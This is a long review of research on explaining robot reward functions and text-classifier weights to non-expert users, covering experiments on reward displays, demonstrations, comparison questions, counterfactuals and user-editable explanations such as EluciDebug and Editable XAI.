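*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) gives a driving example of how a sensible-looking reward can mislead. A safe trip earns 10 points, staying parked earns 0 and a crash loses 50. These rewards rank the outcomes correctly, but a car that crashes on one trip in ten still averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 points per trip, more than it would earn by staying parked. Staying parked would score higher only if the crash penalty exceeded 90 points, or 990 for a car that crashes on one trip in a hundred. A reader can't tell whether 50 is large enough without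 knowing how often the car is likely to crash, which the reward function doesn't specify.

### Showing people the weights

Lindsay Sanneman and Julie Shah have run several experiments on how to explain a robot's reward to people. In *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, they argued that someone who can see the gaps in what a robot has learned should be able to teach it more efficiently. They reported their first results in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022), which compared a broad range of explanations across rewards with different numbers of features.

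Giving people the reward information directly worked well at every level of complexity, which is the best evidence for showing users the objective itself. But the more features a reward had, the less well people understood it and the more work they found it. Workload was also higher when people saw full or nearly full information. The next most effective approach was abstraction, grouping related features and explaining the group. For complex rewards, people found abstractions less demanding and rated them more favourably.

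Sanneman (2023), in *Transparent Value Alignment*, extended this work to people doing several tasks at once or dealing with several robots. Direct and complete information again required more mental effort. Abstractions looked promising, but they had to suit the task and the person. Grouping the laptop and the person under "obstacles" would make the coffee robot's display easier to read, but the user would be less likely to notice that one of them was missing.

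The same work says that "understanding a reward" can mean knowing which features count and how much, or knowing what the robot will do as a result. In an experiment to validate four measures of agreement between a person's reward and a robot's, Sanneman found that the measures fell into these two groups.

### Knowing the weights and predicting the path

In *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023) measured both kinds of understanding. To test knowledge of the weights, they asked people to rank features by importance and compared every pair in that ranking with the true order. Suppose a reward gives the most weight to closeness to a person, then closeness to the laptop, then length. Someone who swaps the last two gets two of the three pairs right. The score is the number of ordered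 pairs the two rankings share, divided by the number of different ordered pairs across both rankings. Here that is two divided by four, or 0.5.

To test prediction, they asked people for the best path and scored it by how far it fell between the best and worst possible:

score = 1 − (reward of best path − reward of chosen path) / (reward of best path − reward of worst path)

The coffee robot's learned costs were 1.2 for route A, 1.3 for C and 1.4 for B. A person who read that objective and picked route C would score 0.5, because C's cost is halfway between the best and the worst. To get a perfect score, they would have to pick route A, which goes over the laptop.

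The first experiment had 51 online participants and used a grid of 25 squares, each with its own reward between −1 and 1. Participants saw a coloured map that grouped the squares into one to eight regions, rather than the 25 individual rewards. Some maps grouped squares with similar rewards, while others deliberately grouped them by something irrelevant, such as their column. The researchers measured each map's error by how badly it predicted the true rewards.

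People did worse on both tests when the error was larger. When the rewards were scattered at random over the grid, the rank correlation between error and score was −0.83 for ranking and −0.68 for choosing a path. When the rewards fell away smoothly from one square, the correlations were −0.97 and −0.63. So people could use an accurate map, but its accuracy correlated more strongly with their scores for ranking the features than with their scores for choosing a path. More detailed maps also meant more work across the two kinds of grid.

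In the second experiment, 47 people learned which colours were valuable and then planned a route that collected coloured samples. The map of values was on a colour chart, separate from the route-planning grid. Better maps still improved their rankings, with weaker correlations (−0.47 and −0.40), but no longer led to significantly better routes. Sanneman and colleagues attribute this partly to lucky guesses, since some people found the best route with a map that contained no useful information, and partly to the extra step of applying the chart's values to the grid. A list of weights beside a slider requires the same step, because the user has to apply "laptop: 0.5" on the screen to the real table and work out where the cup will go.

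Anderson, Dodge and colleagues similarly found that people who understood a system better did not always predict it better. In their study, 124 non-experts examined a computer player in a simple strategy game. Some saw bars showing the predicted rewards of each type for each choice, some saw a map of what influenced the player's choices, some saw both and some saw neither. Only people who saw both described how the player worked significantly better than people who saw neither. They also had the heaviest mental load, and in some situations they predicted the player's next action worse than every other group.

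All these experiments tested only whether people understood the displayed reward. To find a fault, a user must also compare the reward with what they want. This is hardest when a feature is missing, because a wrong weight or a spurious feature appears in the list, where the user can see it and question it. Sanneman and colleagues didn't test whether people would notice a missing feature.

### Choosing between two rewards

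Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues came closer to testing whether people can find faults, though their participants were specialists. They recruited 11 people who worked with reinforcement learning and showed them pairs of reward functions for a simulated creature that had to avoid hunger. The creature moved around a grid of 16 squares with food and water in the corners, and it couldn't eat while it was thirsty. The rewards depended only on whether the creature was hungry and whether it was thirsty.

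To learn the task, participants read a description, took a short quiz, played the game themselves and looked at an expert's ranking of 12 recorded runs. They then had to choose which of two reward functions better matched the expert's preferences. With only the functions and the recordings to go on, they picked the one that led to better behaviour 65% of the time, where guessing would have scored 50%. Six of the 11 did no better than chance. Three made no mistakes, so the task was possible. More time did not solve the problem, since six people spent longer without help than with it and still chose worse. One wrote that it was "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess what will happen".

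The help was a score that measured how closely each reward's ranking matched the expert's, from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. The driving example has four outcomes to rank: a safe trip, staying parked, a crash, and the car that crashes one time in ten. The reward's ranking matches a cautious person's on five of the six possible pairs and differs on whether the unreliable car is better than a parked one, so the score is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67.

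Participants chose correctly 93% of the time when they saw this score, and 95% when they also saw a chart of where the two rankings differed. The same kind of score helped the specialists who adjusted a moon lander's weights in the later study by Muslimani and colleagues. The score works only if the person's own ranking is reliable and the recorded runs are varied enough to expose the fault. If the coffee robot's user had ranked only routes A and B, a laptop weight of 1.5 would have received a perfect score, and the robot would still have taken route C.

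## Does it help to watch the robot, or to be told what it is unsure of?

An owner who can't predict a robot's behaviour from its reward function can run the robot and watch. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* treats this as one of two basic ways to explain a reward. Designers can present the features and their weights, or demonstrate the resulting behaviour, which may work better when the features are hard to interpret. Watching requires no arithmetic, but many different objectives can produce the same behaviour.

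### One path, many objectives

Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, give the example of a self-driving car on an empty highway. A cautious car and an aggressive one both stay in lane at the speed limit, because there are no other cars to react to. A passenger can tell them apart only when the car has to merge and either cuts in ahead of another car or brakes and falls in behind it.

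The coffee robot crosses the laptop at any laptop weight below 0.75, so a user can't tell from one run whether it ignores laptops or just gives them too little weight. Watching it on a table where going around adds only 0.1 m instead of 0.3 m would help, because a robot with a weight of 0.7 would go around and one with a weight of zero would still cross.

Huang and colleagues wrote software to pick such revealing situations. It modeled a passenger who starts with many possible sets of weights in mind and drops those that don't fit what the car does. From 21,216 simulated traffic situations, it chose the ones that would leave this passenger most confident in the true weights. A perfect observer needed only one example, because every other set of weights would have produced a slightly different path. Real people miss such small differences, so the researchers also tried versions in which the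 passenger dropped a set of weights only if it would have produced a clearly different path.

They then showed the chosen examples to 161 online participants, who had to pick the car's path from four options in six new situations. The number of examples barely correlated with performance (0.03), but their variety mattered. People who had seen the car use only one of two possible strategies, such as cutting in, were worse at predicting the other strategy than people who had seen neither. They seemed to assume that the car always behaved as it had in the example.

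The best method of selecting situations significantly beat random selection only after the researchers also made it cover every strategy, and even then the evidence was weak (p = 0.049, uncorrected for multiple comparisons). An owner who watches a new robot for a week sees whatever situations come up, which is closer to random selection. If no difficult case comes up that week, the owner could end up more confident and less accurate.

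### A robot that names a feature

A robot could instead tell its owner which part of the objective it has learned badly. The software must first identify that part, and Merker and colleagues' method does so from the demonstrations themselves.

Suppose someone demonstrates the coffee task ten times. The cup's tilt hardly changes, but its distance from the laptop ranges from ten centimetres to forty. The software calculates how much each feature varies and compares the result with simulated demonstrations in which the person either cared about that feature or ignored it. It then selects the set of neglected features that best explains all the variation. Distance to an apple would also vary widely, so a language model first removes features that few people would consider important for the task.

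The robot states that it is uncertain about, say, distance to the laptop, and asks for demonstrations that focus on it. The software doesn't simply pool these with the old ones. It models the probability of a demonstrated path as proportional to

exp(a₁w₁F₁ + a₂w₂F₂ + … + aₙwₙFₙ)

where each w and F are a feature's weight and total, as before, and each a is the attention the person gave that feature. For the old demonstrations, the software sets attention low for the laptop and high for everything else. For the new ones, it does the reverse. The laptop weight therefore comes mainly from the new demonstrations and the tilt weight from the old.

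This method can detect inconsistent teaching but not a consistent mistake. Someone might always carry the cup high above the table because the arm moves more easily there, even though they would prefer it low. The height would hardly vary, so the software would treat the height as well taught.

### Twelve people and a real arm

Merker and colleagues tested the method with 12 people, who rated their experience of operating robots at 4.2 out of 7 on average. The researchers told them that the robot was "bad at this task", so they didn't have to notice a fault themselves. Each person taught a real robot arm under three conditions, in varying order. Each condition included one task where the robot had learned too little about distance to people and one where it had learned too little about distance to the laptop. Participants guided the arm by hand three times per task.

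| Before the person demonstrated, the robot … | Change in reward | Workload score | Preferred by |
|---|---|---|---|
| only asked for a demonstration | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 people |
| performed the task once (a rollout) | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 people |
| named the feature it was uncertain about | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 people |

The changes in reward are on a scale where 1 is the gap between the best and worst test paths, so the improvement was only about 2% of that gap. But naming the feature was clearly better than either alternative (p < 0.001), and the rollout was no better than no guidance (p = 0.966). The differences in workload and preference could be due to chance.

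The most direct evidence on whether people can locate a fault comes from what participants said about their own demonstrations. They overwhelmingly reported emphasising the right feature when the robot had named the one it was unsure of, but frequently emphasised the wrong one after watching a rollout.

Some people still found the rollout more useful. One said it was easier to identify flaws after seeing the path the robot ranked best, and another liked making the smallest possible change to an existing path. Someone can improve a path this way without knowing which weight made it wrong. The software then has to infer the reason for the change, as it does when someone pushes the arm.

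### Was it the explanation or the weighting?

Naming the feature showed participants where to focus, but it also changed how the software interpreted their demonstrations. Merker and colleagues separated these effects by rerunning the learning on the same data. Without the special weighting, the gain of 0.021 became a loss of 0.017, about the same as in the other two conditions. When they applied the weighting to all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant, although naming the feature still did best.

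Most of the measured gain therefore depended on the software treating the new demonstrations as evidence about one feature. This is reasonable when the robot has just asked the person to focus on that feature, but after watching a rollout, the person may have been thinking about something else.

The explanation changed how people moved the arm, but in conflicting ways. Some participants took the robot's uncertainty about distance to the laptop as a request to show a safe working distance, and brought the cup closer than they had in the other conditions. Others kept it as far away as they could. The average distance hardly changed, but the spread grew. In the task about distance to people, the standard deviation for that feature was 0.099 after the explanation, compared with 0.022 with no guidance. People who know only the name of a feature can't tell whether its weight is too large, too small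 or has the wrong sign, and they would have the same problem if they were setting the weight with a slider.

The experiment also gave people help they wouldn't have at home. They knew all four goals, and they could rely on the robot to name the right feature. If it had named the wrong one, the software would have kept treating its poor data about the feature the person had actually neglected as reliable. Participants responded with demonstrations, so the results don't show whether an explanation would help anyone choose a new weight.

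### When watching works

Gu, Croft and Kulić (2024), in *Demonstration Based Explainable AI for Learning from Demonstration Methods*, got better results from letting people watch the robot. Their 26 participants taught a simulated robot to reach a goal from anywhere on a grid. They were university staff and students, and most reported some familiarity with robotics. After every five demonstrations, one group watched the robot make five runs from different starting points. The software chose these runs so that the robot succeeded about as often in them as it did across the whole grid. The other group saw no runs until the end, though both groups could see an overall performance score.

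Everyone who watched the runs taught the robot to succeed from every square, while four people in the other group never did. Those who watched also needed fewer demonstrations. At the end, they correctly predicted where the robot would finish in 4.8 out of five cases on average, compared with 3.9 for the others. But they weren't more certain of their predictions overall, and they didn't report understanding the robot better.

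Several differences could explain why watching helped here but not in the study by Merker and colleagues. Participants saw five runs at a time instead of one, and a run that never reached a goal had plainly failed. The starting point of a failed run also showed where the robot needed more teaching. One participant concluded that the robot was "not going to learn from one side". The reward had a separate weight for every square, so finding the right part of the grid more or less meant finding the fault. In the coffee task, a path can end in the right place and still be wrong in any of four ways.

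Which runs people watch also matters. Gu and colleagues cite an experiment by Sena and Howard in which people taught better after seeing runs that showed how far the robot's skill extended. Seeing runs from places they had already taught, or had chosen themselves, gave no significant benefit. This is a reason not to rely on owners to choose what to check.

### Choosing between two paths

Comparison questions don't require diagnosis, because a person can prefer one path without knowing why, but the answers can still be ambiguous. CRED, a method by Tung and colleagues, addresses this by changing the scene. It samples several plausible sets of weights, finds the best path for each, and searches for an arrangement of objects or road surfaces in which comparing those paths reveals the most about the person's preferences.

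Tung and colleagues recruited 25 people on a university campus and gave them six comparisons for each of two tasks. They told participants to prefer paths that kept a coffee cup away from electronics in one task and a delivery robot off asphalt roads in the other. The software then inferred the reward weights from their choices. With CRED's questions, the median correlation between the learned reward and the intended one was 0.97 for coffee and 0.78 for deliveries. Two other methods of choosing questions reached 0.75 and 0.51 for coffee, and 0.57 and 0.38 for deliveries. The difference between 0.97 and 0.75 wasn't statistically significant, but the other three differences were. People also found CRED's questions easier and less demanding.

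So people who never see a weight can produce a fairly accurate objective by answering six questions. But the participants knew what to prefer, and the software already had every feature it needed. A high correlation doesn't guarantee good behaviour either. The feeding robot, for example, moved the spoon behind people's heads.

In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues combined comparisons with explanations. Twelve people answered ten questions per task about a simulated arm, and sometimes the robot first named the feature it was uncertain about. When it did, the learned reward was significantly better, the questions were easier and workload was lower. As in the earlier study, the software also interpreted people's answers differently when the robot named the feature, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement in the reward came from each change.

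However, participants didn't significantly prefer the explanations. One liked balancing the features personally, and another wasn't sure how much priority to give the named one. Their unease may have been justified, since in simulations with a single neglected feature, the reward improved over the first few questions and then got worse. This happened because people who consider only the laptop don't reveal how much it should matter relative to spilled coffee.

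The decline also depended on how the software represented weights. To keep their overall size fixed, it required their squares to add up to no more than 1. If the laptop weight rises to 0.9, a tilt weight of 0.8 has to fall to 0.44 or less, even though nobody has said that tilt matters less. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the focus as the robot becomes surer of the named feature, but they haven't tested when to do so.

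### The same scene with one change

A robot that has only handled ceramic and metal mugs might crash into the coffee table while fetching a glass mug, and its owner could easily blame the table. *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with a counterfactual demonstration, which shows what the robot would have done if one thing had been different. In this case, it shows the robot succeeding in the same room with a ceramic mug. The software finds this example by searching for the smallest change to the scene that makes the robot act as the owner wanted.

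The robots in this study had learned to turn images directly into actions, so they had no explicit reward to edit, but people still had to identify the cause of a failure. Peng and colleagues showed 12 failures across three simulated settings to 20 people, only two of whom had worked with machine learning. Participants identified the cause significantly more often when they saw the counterfactual than when they saw only the failure. The benefit was greatest in the most complex setting, where an arm moved objects that came in 29 shapes and 81 colours. Some of the benefit may come from having a second look, because the researchers describe people judging each failure first without the counterfactual and then with it, although they call the comparison between-subject.

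Participants also had to decide whether the change should matter. If the task was to go to the blue object, a counterfactual in which the robot succeeded with a red one didn't fit the goal. Participants recognised this 79% of the time. When they didn't, the robot could have learned to ignore a difference that the task depended on.

In an earlier pilot, five people tried to select every aspect of a scene that mattered to a task without the help of counterfactuals, and none did better than chance. Two included too much because they weren't sure what might affect the robot. The other three included too little because they couldn't imagine scenes other than the one in front of them. When the task was to put an object on a blue pan, they selected the target's colour but not its shape, because it hadn't occurred to them that the target might not be a pan. People could overlook a missing feature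 in a reward function for the same reason.

Counterfactuals require a lot of preparation. The software needs an example of the correct behaviour. A program supplied it in this experiment, but at home the owner would have to. The software also needs a list of everything that might vary and a way to edit each item in the image. If material isn't on the list, the software will never replace the glass mug with a ceramic one.

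### Faults that don't show in behaviour

Some faults have no visible effect until circumstances change. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) describes a test with two computer players of the video game Breakout. One relied on a spurious feature, "hint pixels" that the researchers had added to the screen. Both played almost identically in the recordings, so people couldn't have found the fault by watching the game alone. After watching, 67.7% of 31 students thought the faulty player was following the ball. They then saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the image that most influence a player's choices, and 67.7% identified the hint pixels.

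Reward bars, which show how much reward of each type a player predicts for each choice, can expose a different kind of hidden fault. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) describes an AI strategy-game player that predicted heavy penalties for harming its own side even when it was about to attack an enemy. During training it had made occasional random moves, some of which hit friendly targets, and its predictions still accounted for such moves. In practice, it never seemed to attack its own side unless it had no alternative.

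Only eight of the 124 participants pointed out this fault. All eight were among the half or so who had seen the bars, so most people who saw the bars didn't mention it. But Anderson and colleagues had asked participants to describe how the player made decisions, not to look for faults. People searching for a fault might do better.

Bars also show how the rewards add up in a particular situation, which a list of weights doesn't. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained a Pacman player that received 1 point for an ordinary pill, 5 for a power pill and between 20 and 160 for a ghost. It mostly went after ordinary pills, because the maze contained so many of them. Someone who had read only the list of points would probably have expected it to chase ghosts.

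In two experiments, Septon and colleagues asked people to work out the priorities of several such players. Reward bars helped more than a selection of the players' most decisive moments. Showing both helped further when the players' priorities differed only slightly.

### What each display can help a user locate

| Display | What a user may be able to locate | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| One run | A visible mistake on that path | The feature or weight responsible |
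| Several well-chosen runs | Situations in which the robot fails | The reason it fails there |
| Two paths to choose between | Nothing directly, because the software infers the weights | Which part of the objective was wrong |
| A failure beside a counterfactual success | The aspect of the scene that made the difference | Anything the software can't vary |
| The name of an uncertain feature | A feature that the person taught inconsistently | The right weight, and any consistent mistake |
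| Reward bars or saliency maps | A mistaken expectation or a spurious feature | Anything the robot has no measure of |

These results favour naming the feature when the objective already contains it and only its weight is in doubt. If the feature is missing, the robot can't name it or show a reward bar for it. But an owner who watches the robot carry hot coffee past someone's elbow can see the problem, even though the robot has no feature for closeness to people. Merker and colleagues couldn't have observed this advantage of a rollout, because the robot in their experiment already had all four features that mattered.

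## Do users improve a learned system when they can edit its explanation?

An owner who sees the coffee robot pass too close to someone's elbow still has to change its objective. Few studies have tested whether untrained people can make that kind of change to a robot's reward function. The most complete evidence comes from programs that classify text by learning a list of words and a weight for each one.

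### Correcting the explanation

Suppose Alice wants her email program to put messages from her colleague Bob in a "sports" folder if they mention hockey and in a "project" folder if they are about work she and Bob share. She could move messages by hand and let the program learn from that, but it might learn to put everything from Bob in the "sports" folder. By the time she had enough messages to correct this, the hockey season could be over.

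Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) use this example in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* to introduce explanatory debugging, in which the program explains each prediction and the user corrects the program by changing the explanation. Alice would look at the words that count towards each folder, add any missing ones and remove those that don't matter. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) describes explanatory debugging as the first framework to use explanations explicitly in interactive machine learning, where people repeatedly correct a model and see how it responds.

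Three of its principles concern what users see. An explanation should be truthful, so it mustn't present the model as simpler than it is. It should also be complete, but it shouldn't overwhelm people. The last two are hard to reconcile, because a list of the ten most important words is easy to read but leaves out most of a model that uses 10,000. One solution is to choose a model small enough to explain in full.

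The other four principles concern corrections. Users should be able to make corrections in the explanation itself, and to undo them. The program should always act on every correction. Kulesza and colleagues cite research on learning thermostats in which owners stopped giving feedback when it seemed to have no effect. The program should also show small changes, since one edit is often too weak to move a message to another folder. The coffee robot's owner had this problem after raising the laptop weight from 0.5 to 0.7. The robot still took route A, but a display could have shown A's lead over route C shrinking from 0.1 to 0.02.

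### How an edit enters the program

To test these principles, Kulesza and colleagues built EluciDebug, which looks like an email program and sorts messages into two folders, one for hockey and one for baseball. It uses naive Bayes, a standard method that compares how often each word occurs in the messages already in each folder:

P(word, given folder) = (virtual count + real count) / (sum of all virtual counts + sum of all real counts)

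The real count is the number of times the word has occurred in that folder's messages. The virtual count is normally 1, and it prevents a word that hasn't occurred there yet from having a probability of zero. To sort a new message, the program multiplies the probabilities of all the message's words by the folder's share of the messages already sorted. It does this for each folder and picks the one with the larger result.

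Each word has one bar for hockey and one for baseball. Dragging a bar upwards raises the word's virtual count for that folder. Suppose the program uses ten words, each with a virtual count of 1. Together they have occurred 100 times in the hockey messages, and two of those were "stanley", as in the Stanley Cup. The probability of "stanley" in the hockey folder is then (1 + 2) / (10 + 100) = 3/110, or about 0.027. If the user drags the word's hockey bar until its virtual count is 11, the probability becomes (11 + 2) / (20 + 100) = 13/120, or about 0.108. Each "stanley" in a message now favours hockey about four times as strongly as before.

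The edit also lowers the values of words the user hasn't touched, because it makes the denominator larger. The value of a word with 20 real uses falls from 21/110 (0.19) to 21/120 (0.175).

If an edit's virtual count stayed the same, the edit would lose influence as the folder filled up. With ten times as many real occurrences of every word, the same drag would raise the probability of "stanley" only from 0.021 to 0.030. EluciDebug therefore recalculates the virtual counts as people sort more messages.

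This arithmetic is similar to a robot's reward function. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the program multiplies each word's count by a weight and adds the results. The words are the features, and a user changes a weight by dragging a bar.

### Editing against labelling

Kulesza and colleagues recruited 77 people who had taken at most an introductory programming course. Everyone had 30 minutes to make the program's predictions as accurate as possible, starting with five sorted messages in each folder and 1,185 unsorted ones. Forty people, the editors, could change the words and label messages with the folder they belonged in. The other 37, the labellers, saw no explanations and could only label messages.

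The researchers measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect program. Suppose 100 messages are about hockey and the program puts 90 messages in the hockey folder, 72 of them correctly. Its precision is 72/90, or 0.8, and its recall is 72/100, or 0.72. The F1 score is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is about 0.76 here.

The editors' programs averaged 0.85 and the labellers' 0.77. On average, the editors added 34.5 words, removed 8.2 and adjusted the importance of words 18.3 times. They kept fewer than three of the ten words they had started with. They also labelled 47 messages each, compared with 182 for the labellers. Each of the editors' actions improved the program about twice as much as each of the labellers' did.

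In a second analysis, Kulesza and colleagues retrained the programs after the session using every word in the labelled messages. The labellers' programs then scored higher than the editors', averaging 0.94 compared with 0.87.

Both results can hold because the two analyses gave the groups different material. During the session, the labellers' program used only ten words, which it chose again after each label. Editors could lengthen their list, and finished with about 36 words on average. So the labellers had supplied a lot of information that their program couldn't use. In earlier tests, letting the program choose 50 words instead of ten hadn't improved its accuracy, which suggests that the editors' choice of words also mattered. However, the value of a longer list may depend on how many messages people have labelled.

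Retraining the programs on all the words removed the labellers' handicap, but it also discarded the edits, so the editors' score of 0.87 doesn't measure how well they had edited. It used only the labels, and the labellers had labelled 182 messages to the editors' 47. Even with every word included, the labellers' programs never did better than the editors' after the same number of actions. Kulesza and colleagues didn't report a program that combined all the words with the edits, which might have beaten both groups.

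Labelling a message took only about ten seconds in this experiment. Even so, three editors labelled nothing, and the least active labeller labelled more messages than the average editor. The researchers think the editing tools drew people away from labelling, and that doing some of both would have worked better.

### What the editors understood

Afterwards, participants took a test of their mental model, which is their understanding of how the program worked. They read three short messages about swimming and tennis and were to assume that the program had learned from only those. They then predicted where the program would put 12 new messages and explained why. Only the explanations were scored, so participants got no credit for lucky guesses.

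| What decided where the message went | Maximum score | Editors | Labellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A word with an obvious link to the topic | 8 | 7.3 | 6.7 |
| A word with no obvious link to the topic | 8 | 6.8 | 2.8 |
| The number of messages in each folder | 8 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Total | 24 | 15.8 | 10.4 |

The editors' total was 52% higher than the labellers', and about three-quarters of the difference came from words with no obvious link to the topic. But during the test the editors could see a list of the program's important words, like the one they had used while editing, and the labellers couldn't. Some of the difference may therefore come from reading the list rather than from anything the editors learned in the previous half hour.

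Most people in both groups understood that individual words mattered but missed the effect of folder size, which applied to all messages alike. Most editors missed it even though EluciDebug had displayed folder size in every explanation. People with higher test scores tended to have more accurate programs, but the rank correlation was only 0.28.

### Does a better mental model help?

Three years earlier, in *Tell Me More?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012) had tried teaching people directly. Their 62 participants, only one of whom was familiar with computer science, used an internet radio service called AuPair at home for five days. They could rate songs, complain that one was too mellow, or tell a station to prefer or avoid music with a certain description. Everyone had a 15-minute lesson on the controls, and about half had another 15 minutes on how AuPair chose songs, including how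 it measured similarity between artists.

The people who received the extra lesson understood AuPair better at the start, and they still did five days later. Using the service didn't significantly improve either group's understanding, but the people without the extra lesson became more confident that they understood it. Their certainty rating rose from 4.5 to 5.25 out of 7, almost as high as that of the people who had received the lesson.

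However, the taught group wasn't significantly more satisfied with its playlists, and people's final level of understanding didn't predict satisfaction. But people whose understanding grew most over the five days were more likely to feel that adjusting AuPair had been worth the effort.

Kulesza and colleagues take this as evidence that a better mental model makes corrections more effective. The evidence is weak because improvement in understanding accounted for only 7% of the variation in those ratings, and people who started with a poor understanding had more room to improve. The researchers also could not independently check whether a station had got better, since only the listener could judge that.

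### Choosing what to change

EluciDebug began with only ten words because an earlier program had shown people far too many. That program, an email sorter described in *Why-Oriented End-User Debugging of Naive Bayes Text Classification* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2011), used about 6,000 words, each with a slider that ran from "required" to "forbidden". Twenty-two students without a computer science background used it in pairs for 40 minutes and talked as they worked, so the researchers could record every point where they got stuck.

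The pairs ran into an average of 29 difficulties while filing about 16 messages. In 40% of these, they couldn't decide which word or message to change. In another 28%, they had trouble working out how their changes had combined to produce the current predictions. One student made "resume" a required word, saw the message stay where it was and asked, "Why didn't it change it?" Only 12% were about which way to drag a slider or how far. The students got stuck as often at the end of the session as at the beginning.

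The students mostly wanted concrete advice about which words to change and by how much, and they wanted to preview the result. A robot's reward function may have only four or five features, so choosing one to change should be much easier than choosing among thousands of words. But the features still interact. When the coffee robot's owner added a feature for closeness to a person, the robot could still go back over the laptop because of the existing weight.

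In feature labelling, people can avoid setting weights by just saying which words indicate which topic. Wong, Oberst and colleagues (2011), in *End-User Feature Labeling*, tested this with 43 people, mostly students, none of whom studied computer science. Participants read 24 messages about computers, things for sale, medicine and outer space, each marked with its topic. They had 12 minutes to highlight anything that would help a program recognise the topics, and they made about 32 suggestions each.

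On average, these suggestions made the sorting program significantly more accurate. They helped less than words chosen by a calculation over the whole collection of messages. Some people's suggestions made the program worse, which can happen even when an edit is sensible.

Participants chose words related in meaning to the topic. Ten of them picked "sale", which the calculation also ranked first. Nobody picked "writes", the word it ranked first for medicine. That word may have separated this collection of messages well, but it has nothing to do with medicine, and a person who wanted a dependable medical folder might be right to leave it out. A robot's user could reject a spurious feature for the same reason, if the feature had a name they understood.

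Forty percent of the suggestions weren't in the program's vocabulary, which is the most encouraging result for repairing a missing feature. People proposed phrases such as "space shuttle" and combinations such as "cold" with "flu". Adding these made the program slightly more accurate than using only the existing features. The phrases were at least as informative as the existing words people chose, but the combinations of separate words were much less informative.

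### Newer tests of editable explanations

Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, tested corrections under favourable conditions. In two experiments, 713 people recruited online saw blurred photographs, each with a box that supposedly showed where a program had detected a face. They had six seconds to confirm the box or drag it to the right place. The conditions were favourable because everyone knows what a face looks like and any mistake was visible where they had to correct it.

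When the box was already right, people's answers covered 80% of the correct area on average in one experiment and 84% in the other. When it was wrong, they covered 69% in both. Part of this gap arose because one click on "confirm" gave a perfect answer for a correct box, while a wrong box needed careful dragging. Pesenti and colleagues had made up the program's answers, so the experiments measured how good the corrections were, but not whether they would improve a real model.

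People may not make corrections at all unless an experiment requires them to respond. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025), 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with advice from a model. The model first identified facts such as the total of the player's cards, then used them to recommend a move. Of the 52 people who could correct these facts with sliders, 23 did. Some of the others had little to correct because their version of the model was right about 99% of the time.

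The players made 243 corrections, but only 29 changed the model's recommendation. As with the coffee robot's laptop weight, moving a slider often had no visible result. Furby and colleagues found no significant gain in how well people and the model played together. Each correction also applied only to the current hand and left the model unchanged. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) describes a method that does change the model, by removing the features that people mark as spurious, but those people were computer science graduate students.

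*Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) let people without special training change the model itself. The 43 participants, university students studying 18 different subjects, worked with models that predicted income, house prices and heart disease from four or five readable attributes, such as age and cholesterol. The explanation was a small decision tree. One group could only read it, a second could edit it, and a third could also ask software to improve their edits.

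The researchers gave everyone a guideline rule for each task and trained the original model on data with a different pattern, so that the person and the model would disagree. Editing brought the models closer to the guideline. On data that followed it, the unedited models were right 50% of the time, the edited models 71%, and those edited with the software's help 76%, though the overall difference between the groups wasn't statistically significant. The edits also made the models less accurate on their original training data.

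People who edited their model were much better at predicting its answers. For heart disease, those who edited without help predicted 89% of the answers correctly before looking at the tree, compared with 61% for those who had only read it. Chen and colleagues attribute this to active learning, because people remember what they produce better than what they read. But the groups were predicting different models. The editors could start from the guideline, and their final trees were about three changes away from it, while the unedited trees were almost 14 away. One participant said, "I know the rule well because I created it." So the editors may have replaced an unfamiliar model with a familiar one without learning much about the original.

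People had trouble with numbers here too. In a preliminary study with 14 students, one of their most frequent requests was for help with cut-off values, such as the blood pressure at which a prediction should change. When the software could adjust the values and rearrange the tree, average editing time fell from 7.2 minutes to 3.4.

Chen and colleagues also simulated labelling for the heart disease task, and the result was similar to that of the EluciDebug experiment. A model needed 148 labelled cases to match the one that people had edited with the software's help. The researchers estimate that labelling that many would take about 16 minutes.

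### From words to robot features

All these systems make one prediction at a time. In *Improving User Mental Models of XAI Systems with an Inclusive Design Approach*, Hamid, Moussaoui and colleagues (2024) studied a program that is closer to a robot because it chooses a series of moves, in a larger version of noughts and crosses. The 69 participants, who had never taken a course in artificial intelligence, read explanations of how the program scored each square but couldn't edit anything.

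Redesigned explanations with exact scores and a list of the five best moves raised the average mental-model score from 109 to 129, a difference that was barely significant on a one-sided test for improvement. The redesign didn't make people better at predicting the program's next move. Anderson and colleagues had found a similar gap between people's ability to describe a game-playing program and their ability to predict its moves. Likewise, an owner who understands a robot's objective could choose a reasonable edit and still misjudge the path the robot would take as a result.

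Robot features can also be harder to interpret than words. Anyone who follows hockey can decide whether "stanley" belongs in the hockey folder, but few people could say whether a joint angle belongs in a reward function. Even a feature with a familiar name has a weight in unfamiliar units. Adding a feature is also harder, because a program can count occurrences of "space shuttle" as soon as someone highlights it, but a robot can't penalise closeness to a person until it can detect people and measure their distance from the cup.

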